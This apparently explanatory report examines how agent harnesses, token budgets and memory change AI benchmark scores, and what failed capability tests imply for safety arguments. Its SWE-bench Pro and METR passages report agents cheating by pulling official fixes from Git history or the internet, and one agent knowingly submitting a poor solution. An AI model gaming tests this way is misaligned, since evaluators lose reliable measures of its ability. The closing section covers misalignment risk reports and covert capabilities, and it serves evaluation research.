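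When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials or access, and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted it, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups. A correction may concern something the agent had no chance to learn, but people must have already given some of this context in an earlier session, and stored notes could have supplied it. Missing access is a different problem, because a company may have withheld it on purpose. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

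## The same model in different harnesses: how far scores move

Anthropic's shop got better models and better tools over the same months. Evaluators can separate their effects by giving one model the same tasks in different harnesses. Some have found almost no difference, while others have seen a model's score fall from 54% to 6%.

### Small differences in score, large ones in cost

In February 2026, the evaluation group METR compared its own harnesses with two commercial ones. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

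METR used bootstrapping to check whether the differences could be due to chance. This method repeatedly draws a random set of tasks from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the results to show how much they depend on which tasks were in the test. Claude Code and ReAct were about even, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

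Raising Opus's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million per task barely changed its time horizon. METR had used the 8 million budget in both harnesses, and the results in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by that point, so more tokens might have helped.

The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts telling agents not to give up early, could improve the results moderately.

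*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates in any two harnesses differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also tended to fail in the same ways with both models. For example, agents in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while those in OpenHands-SDK often reached the turn limit.

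Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, describes a similar result from a September 2026 test by the research centre imec. On 64 software tasks, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 in Codex and 32 in Claude Code, but the Claude Code runs used twice as much computing time.

### One model's scores on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the software repair benchmark on which the Argus team tested its harness, seems to show a larger effect. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower score comes from Scale AI, which released the benchmark and, according to Scale Labs, tested models in the open-source harness SWE-Agent. The higher score is harder to trace. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took it from Morph, and Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported.

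Other groups have tested the same model. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) gives results from Augment Code, which makes the Auggie agent. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used Terminus-2, a harness that provides only a command line.

| Harness for Opus 4.5 | Source of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
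| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own test | Anthropic, cited by CAIS | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported, cited by Quesma | 55.4% |

The 55.4% is well above the other scores. Augment Code's figure for Claude Code is more than five points lower, though Augment Code has a reason to make its own agent look best. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so the gap between 45.9% and 49.8% could be chance. If we leave out the 55.4%, a plain command line scores about as well as any of the finished products.

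Settings may matter as much as the choice of harness. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, an automated list of published results, lists Opus 4.5 at 51.6% in SWE-Agent, while Scale measured 45.9% in the same harness. According to Morph, Scale's leaderboard also mixes results from models that had 50 turns to finish a task with results from models that had 250.

Access to a project's Git history can inflate scores. The history is useful memory in ordinary work, but it may contain the answer in a test built from problems people have already solved. CAIS found agents looking up the official fix in the history or downloading it from the internet, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. According to a bug report cited by Morph, Opus 4.6 exploited the history in 21% of 100 tasks in another simple harness. An agent could therefore score higher in a harness that provides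 more memory because cheating is easier there.

### A controlled test with a gap of 28 points

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses across five models. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each, and published the hypotheses before collecting data. All the models ran with reasoning switched off.

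The baseline was a ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model makes a plan in one prompt, carries it out in another, and in a third either accepts the answer or sends it back for a new plan. In the planner-executor harness, the model makes one plan and then follows it in a fresh prompt. The success rates below are for the harder questions and exclude runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's web tool.

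| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus had the largest gap, at 28 points, although Starace had expected the choice of harness to matter less for stronger models. Because of the fault, 43 of Opus's 258 runs in the planner-actor-rater harness are missing, but none of its ReAct runs are. Counting all 43 as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points, and counting them all as successes widens it to about 31.

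The missing runs probably weren't a random sample. Starace traces the fault to runs in which compaction had removed earlier tool calls containing web addresses. The error code suggests the service then rejected requests to open an address because it no longer appeared in the conversation. Runs long enough to need compaction probably involved harder questions, so leaving them out would inflate the scores of the harnesses that lost them.

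The harnesses also had different tools. All three had a shell and Python, but the ReAct loop had a web browser instead of the others' search tool, and had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of tools and structure. ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine and six in the other harnesses. Starace treats the higher count as a feature of the harness, but moving through web pages one at a time takes more calls than searching.

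The planner-actor-rater and planner-executor harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them gives a cleaner test. Scores differed by about one point for Opus and under five points for Sonnet and GPT-5.5. But Gemini scored 11 points higher in the planner-executor harness, and Haiku scored 26 points lower.

### Large gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) introduced a common system for testing agents (HAL) and reported an initial study of 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Some of HAL's largest gaps between harnesses are on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which has 50 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, scored 54% and 6%.

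Each figure comes from a single run, but gaps this large are very unlikely to be chance. The SWE-Agent runs also cost roughly three to four times as much, before any discount for caching. The agents in the general-purpose harness may have stopped too early, or may have lacked something they needed. The leaderboard doesn't list the tools in each harness, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

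HAL's team found another large gap on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's standard harness, CORE-Agent. The score rose to 78% when Carlini, who ran the compiler project, tried Claude Code instead. Grading errors had also understated the agent's ability, and correcting them raised the score another 17 points, to 95%.

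A model and its predecessor can score best in different harnesses. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, almost 10 points more than in Claude Code. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

### Do missing tools explain the gaps?

Many of these results would be consistent with one another if a model needed a shell, access to files and enough context, but gained little from further refinements to the harness. Removing one of those three would then lower its score a lot. The table lists what the agents had in the plainer or lower-scoring harness, as a test of this explanation.

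| Comparison | What that harness provided | Gap | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Opus 4.5 | A simple loop for taking actions | None measurable | Yes |
| CAIS, Opus 4.5 | A command line only | None measurable against Anthropic's score | Yes |
| Starace, Opus 4.7 | A shell and browser, but no search tool or text editor | 14 to 28 points | Possibly |
| Starace, Haiku 4.5 | The same tools as the better harness | 20 to 26 points | No |
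| CAIS, GPT-5 | A command line only | 25 points | No |
| HAL's team, Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | Enough tools for Opus 4.1 to score 51% | 36 points | No |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, three models | All available tools and a long history | 8.5 to 13 points | No |

The ARC-AGI-3 and MERIT results support the second half of the explanation well, since agents that lost their history did far worse. But the first half is too strong, because scores can change a lot even when the basics are in place.

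The clearest counterexample comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three versions of a harness. The minimal version had every tool and kept up to about 200,000 tokens of history, but it never retried a failed tool call or checked the agent's work. The improved version cut the context to 32,000 tokens, summarised older steps and retrieved the relevant ones, offered fewer tools and explained errors more clearly. The full version added checks after each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

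GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% with the minimal version and 65.5% with the full one, and the other two models gained 8.5 points each. The minimal version had more tools and more room for history, so a lack of either can't explain its lower scores. In the logs, its agents often ran out of steps or lost track of relevant information in their long transcripts. Agents in the improved version sometimes fixed the reported bug but broke something else, and the full version's checks often caught this. The theoretical case for long tasks predicted both problems.

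The researchers conclude that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. In their experiment, changing the model within one version of the harness moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. But by design, the three models had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and one version of the harness was weak. Comparing GPT-5.4 with a model from 2023 would have given a very different ratio of harness effect to model effect.

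Familiarity with a harness's tools may explain some of the other exceptions. CAIS found that Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points over the bare command line, and the scores of the smaller mini and nano versions by 12 and 15. If OpenAI trains its models to use tools like those in Codex, small models may rely on them more than large ones. Yet GPT-5, which gained 25 points in the CAIS comparison, did no better in Codex than in Triframe when METR tested it. Triframe's choice among several proposals may make up for its unfamiliar tools, or familiar tools may matter less for METR's tasks. Running GPT-5 in Codex, Triframe and Terminus-2 on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

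Adding tools can also make an agent worse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

### Whether harnesses agree on the best model

A change of harness could raise every model's score by 20 points without changing their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well different harnesses agree on which models are better. The analysis uses 29,923 runs from HAL, covering 54 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

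Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (plausible range 0.63 to 0.95) and only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark (almost zero to 0.58). Both estimates are rough, and each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, which is very little evidence about harnesses in general. High agreement also doesn't mean that individual scores stay the same when the harness changes, as Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench shows.

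More tasks would hardly help. Let V be the variance in how good the models are overall, F the variance in how well particular models suit particular harnesses, and k the number of harnesses. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of the ranking of models can't exceed

V / (V + F/k).

If F is twice V, the ceiling is 0.5 with two harnesses and 0.83 with ten. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks helps more, raising projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

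The leaderboards rank complete systems, each consisting of one model in one harness, much more reliably than they rank models alone, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.15 to 0.84. A customer can therefore use HAL to see fairly precisely which of its tested agents did best, but it is much less useful for predicting which model would do best in a different harness.

### The model or the whole system

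Evaluators disagree about which of these to measure. CAIS uses one plain harness for every model to compare companies fairly. ARC Prize originally kept its harness bare for similar reasons. With a shared harness, a rise in scores from one model to the next can't come from better software around the model. Willison makes the same case for using one system prompt, but notes that such a test doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

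An elaborate harness can also do the work that the test is supposed to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a test of collecting trade records. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left the model to decide how to handle these steps and graded the records directly, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two small open models.

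One argument for testing the whole system is that a customer who buys Claude Code or Codex gets its memory, tools and running costs along with the model, and never uses the model in a bare loop. Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's performance is a property of the model and harness together. HAL's team first assumed that one harness would serve all models reasonably well, but started to reconsider after the CORE-Bench result. If companies train models for their own harnesses, a shared harness may favour whichever model happens to suit it.

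Tests of complete systems and tests that isolate the model are both useful, but one can't replace the other. A company choosing a finished product should look at system scores, including cost. A researcher who wants to know whether models are improving needs to hold the harness fixed, and preferably repeat the comparison in several harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either a fixed harness or a deliberate comparison of several, provided that evaluators publish the details, including the tools, the context limit, how the harness compresses history and whether any memory persists.

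Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that a score measures a model's ability only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test. Suppose a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can keep track of a long project, but the harness writes the progress notes and chooses which ones to show the model. A good score then measures the whole system. To test the model's own record-keeping, the harness should supply the storage and let the model decide what to write and when to read it.

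Some evaluators already publish both kinds of result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* normally uses a simple loop with a shell and a file editor, but also includes results from Claude Code and Codex. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative harness to see whether a score is fragile. Doing so on CORE-Bench would have shown that Opus 4.5 could solve almost twice as many tasks as it did with the standard harness.

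## Token budgets, and what a failed capability test shows

An evaluator who has chosen a harness still has to decide when to stop the agent. Many evaluators set a token budget, the total number of tokens an agent may use on a task, and count a run that reaches it as a failure. The score alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the task, needed more tokens, or lost track of its own work.

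### What larger budgets add

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this limit matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results on two sets of security tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

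The harness was a simple loop of actions and results. Unlike a typical test, it allowed much larger token budgets, compacted the transcript whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and let the agent submit up to 999 answers, of which the best one counted. In half the runs, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer was right.

The table shows the average gain from increasing the usual token budget to the larger one. If the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

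| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

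The gains on software are small mainly because evaluators already use large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but does not specify whether that means percentage points. Most of this gain evidently comes before budgets reach the upper end of the usual range. The figure of 1.3 points for TerminalBench probably also understates the effect of the usual limits, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

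In 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback, the harness stopped the agent because it kept submitting the same answer. A larger token budget couldn't have changed those runs, but a harness that prompted the agent to test its answer differently might have.

On the medical questions, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and the models had no tools on the medical test. This fits the earlier argument that tools prolong useful work by letting an agent catch its errors. But the models may also have lacked the medical knowledge, which checking would not supply.

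Repeated answers helped on the medical questions, even though longer runs didn't. The share of runs that reached a set score was 14 percentage points higher for the best answer than for the first. Part of that gain comes from scoring the best answer, since models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who received several answers wouldn't know which to keep.

### Budget and memory together

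Every run had compaction available, so the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the budget. The budget is also hard to use up without some form of memory. AISI's budgets include input as well as output tokens, so the agent uses more of its budget each time it rereads the transcript. At 2,000 tokens a step, an agent would reach the compaction threshold after using about four million tokens, and would fill a 200,000-token window after about ten million. Without compaction or another way to continue, most of a 50-million-token budget would go unused.

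Comparing one long run with several short ones gives some indirect evidence about the value of memory, because separate runs share none. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten runs, each with a tenth of the budget, together solved more tasks than one run with the full budget. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison favours short runs because it counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds, whereas a user would have to identify the successful run. Even so, three of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with one long run, apparently because their accumulated history helped more than fresh starts.

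Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, extended the comparison to 100 million tokens. They gave four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 14 open-ended problems in which a solution can always improve. Their standard for comparison comes from a simple argument. Suppose one group makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m, all equally good on average. The best attempt of all is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the first group wins with probability

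n / (n + m).

If attempts are independent, a session with ten times as many attempts as another will get the better best result 10 times in 11. A session that learns from its history should win more often than that. The agents did at first, but after the first few compactions they improved no faster than they would have with repeated fresh starts, and eventually more slowly.

Liu and colleagues tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 on one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens into different numbers of sessions. By their ratings, the best of three sessions would beat one long session about 82% of the time, and the best of ten short sessions would beat it about 89% of the time. Some history was therefore useful, but beyond a certain point it was less useful than a new start. The researchers suggest that agents get stuck on an early approach. If so, an agent might stop improving even though it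 remembers everything.

The agents' progress slowed, but the best human programmers in contests lasting 10 to 14 days made larger gains as time went on. The researchers chose contestants with the best final results, which favours people who improved late. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a flat curve as the model's limit, because a harness that uses history better might keep the curve rising.

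### Newer models and a steeper trend

Newer models gained more from large token budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. The main exception was the medical questions, where old and new models differed little. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

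The effect is clearest in the security tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the last. In a longer simulated exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

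AISI also estimated the length of security task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Older models gained less, so the larger budget made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper among models released over the past year.

To see how much that matters, take AISI's earlier estimate that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months when measured with 2.5 million tokens. A trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. After a year, the slower trend multiplies the horizon by about 6 and the faster one by about 17. (This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.)

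A larger budget matters less on some tasks. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on its software tasks and saw only a modest effect beyond 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues' software results are similar. An evaluator therefore has to measure the budget's effect on each set of tasks.

### From a minute's work to a week's

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve them, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 security tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law,

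tokens ≈ c · tᵇ,

where t is the human time, c is a constant and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI summarises this as thousands of tokens for a minute-long task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These round figures rise faster than the fitted curve. From a minute to an hour, they imply a thousandfold increase in tokens, while the curve predicts an increase of 18 to 60 times. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the curve predicts an increase of 13 to 40 times, so a week-long task would reach a billion tokens only if the hour-long task used at least 25 million.

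The curve may underestimate how many tokens long tasks need, because solutions that exceed the budget never appear in the data. But more agents solve short tasks, and the lowest token count among many solutions is likely to be lower than the lowest among a few, which makes the curve look too steep.

A billion tokens is still a realistic amount for some long projects. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. METR reported in June 2026 that current agents can complete some such tasks that would take people weeks. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on MirrorCode that earlier models couldn't make.

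High token use doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is inefficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more computation because a task is larger from using more computation relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. If tokens per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer, much of the growth in token use could come from larger tasks.

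This relationship also shows when a test of long tasks becomes a test of memory. Most of the tokens in a long run are earlier text that the agent rereads, so dividing the total by the size of the context window overstates how many windows the new text would fill. In one of Liu and colleagues' sessions, the service hadn't already processed only about three million of the 100 million tokens. At that ratio, a billion tokens would include about 30 million new ones, which would fill about 30 windows of one million tokens each, compared with the thousand that simple division gives.

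The number of windows could be smaller still if the agent resends its history at every step. At 2,000 new tokens a step, such an agent uses about 250 million tokens to fill a million-token window once, so a billion tokens would fill it only four times. The same billion would fill a 200,000-token window about 100 times. A thousand windows is therefore probably far too high an estimate for this kind of agent, but a project of this size needs some way to carry information forward in every case.

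The work also has to form a single project. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent could solve each one without knowing about the others. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent needs to know what it has already tried.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

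Let s(M, H, B) be the success rate of model M in harness H with budget B. The best that the model could do on the same tasks is

c(M) = max s(M, H, B),

taken over every possible harness and budget. Apart from chance and errors in scoring, any measured success rate is a lower bound on c(M). A score of zero is therefore compatible with any level of ability. It shows that the tested combination failed, and it becomes evidence about the model only once evaluators have tried good alternatives.

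A successful test is limited in a different way, because a model that does well on tidy tasks may do badly at ordinary work, where instructions are vague and nobody has written an automatic check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

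METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the model a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's tasks. METR accepts that the model might have achieved a longer one with another harness, so the figure is a lower bound on what it can do on those tasks. But METR also treats its benchmark results as "rough upper-bound estimates" of real-world capability. It had seen earlier agents solve hour-long programming tasks but make disastrous mistakes when running a vending machine or organising a party.

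The two readings are compatible because the first is about METR's own tasks under the best conditions, and the second is about ordinary work under ordinary conditions. The second is also based on past agents, so it could stop being true.

METR's test tasks are self-contained, and METR compares agents with people who are new to the project. Ordinary work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. An agent that loses this information will do worse at work than in the test, while an agent with good records of a project may do better than its score suggests.

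METR checked whether it was underestimating the model. It estimated a horizon of under an hour in OpenAI's Codex harness, and a simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed worse than METR's own, though these comparisons used slightly different tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model cheated would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both estimates are well within the original margin of error, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

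A set of tasks can also be too easy or too short to measure a strong model. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A larger token budget doesn't solve that problem, because the test needs longer tasks.

### When safety depends on what a model can't do

A low score can be evidence that an AI system is unable to do serious harm. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considers two dangers: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and AI acquiring the resources to operate independently of people. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, barring a major breakthrough. It thought this was too low for either danger, partly because agents did worse in the real world than on benchmarks.

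This argument needs an upper bound on capability, but a test directly provides only a lower bound. If a better harness had made the time horizon 50% longer, the same projection would have passed 20 hours, the highest level that METR's argument covered. METR would then have needed a new argument, although the result wouldn't have shown that the models were dangerous. The conclusion therefore depended on METR's checks on budgets and harnesses.

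Capability limits were still central to risk assessments in late 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

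Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models is low, but finds it plausible that the models have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

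A safety argument based on limited capabilities has to cover the systems that people run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such agents may have larger token budgets, better tools and more stored information about the company than the same model has in a public benchmark. Better memory could also make an agent more capable without a change to the model, so a company that reassesses risk only when it releases a model could miss the increase.

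In one example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a company required stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, the two-million-token test would wrongly suggest that the model didn't need them. But the 30% figure would exaggerate the danger from someone who could afford only two million tokens. AISI therefore recommends testing with both small and large budgets.

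### Testing memory, tools and budget

If an agent fails a company's first test of whether it can manage a month-long software project, the company should start by recording the agent's tools and context window, what the harness compacted or deleted, and which files and notes survived between sessions. It should also record the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, how many answers the agent could submit, and what feedback it received. Evaluators often omit these details. Of the 61 sources on earlier tests that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit.

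The company should then remove one component at a time and repeat the test. For memory, it should decide whether to remove the notes, the transcript, the Git history or all three. For tools, it should separate the ability to read information from the abilities to change files and run tests. It should also try adding anything the first harness lacked, since removing components can't show whether a missing one would have helped.

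Budget and memory need to vary together. Suppose the company gets these success rates:

| | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No notes between sessions | 20% | 23% |
| Notes between sessions | 22% | 45% |

Adding notes to the weakest set-up raises the score by 2 points, and a larger budget raises it by 3, so neither seems useful. Adding both raises it by 25 points. Removing the notes from the strongest set-up lowers the score by 22 points, and cutting its budget lowers it by 23. The company can't add these two losses, because each includes the gain that comes only from having both.

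Next, the company should plot success against the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a curve is still rising by comparing the full budget with half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

g is the number of points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the curve continued at the same slope. If success rises from 41% at 25 million tokens to 45% at 50 million, g is about 13, so the final score is clearly a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve with g below 1 as nearly flat. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" in a similar way, by checking whether a model still solves new kinds of tasks as the budget grows.

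A flat curve needs more investigation, because the harness may have stopped the run early or filled the context window with unhelpful history. The company should compare one long run with several fresh runs that have the same total token budget. If the fresh runs do much better, the long run may have become stuck or lost something important.

Transcripts can help show which of these happened. An agent has probably lost information if it repeats an experiment that already failed, asks for a fact it was given earlier, or breaks an instruction that compaction removed. If the relevant fact was in its context window but it drew the wrong conclusion, more storage is unlikely to help. Many failures will be ambiguous, so two people should classify a sample separately and compare their answers. AISI has published guidance on transcript analysis and on elicitation experiments, which try to bring out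 a model's best performance.

These tests can be expensive. AISI's security runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, running 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550, or up to $14,200 for all four combinations in the table. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a cheaper method in which evaluators test every model briefly and spend heavily only on the best. That works when the ranking stays the same at larger budgets, but it could discard a model whose advantage appears only in long runs.

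The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the harness. Opus 4.5 and its predecessor did best in different harnesses, so the old settings may not suit a new model. If a full repeat is too expensive, the company can start with the tasks the agent failed, where an improvement would show most clearly. It should also include some tasks the agent passed, because new memory or tools can interfere with work that used to succeed.
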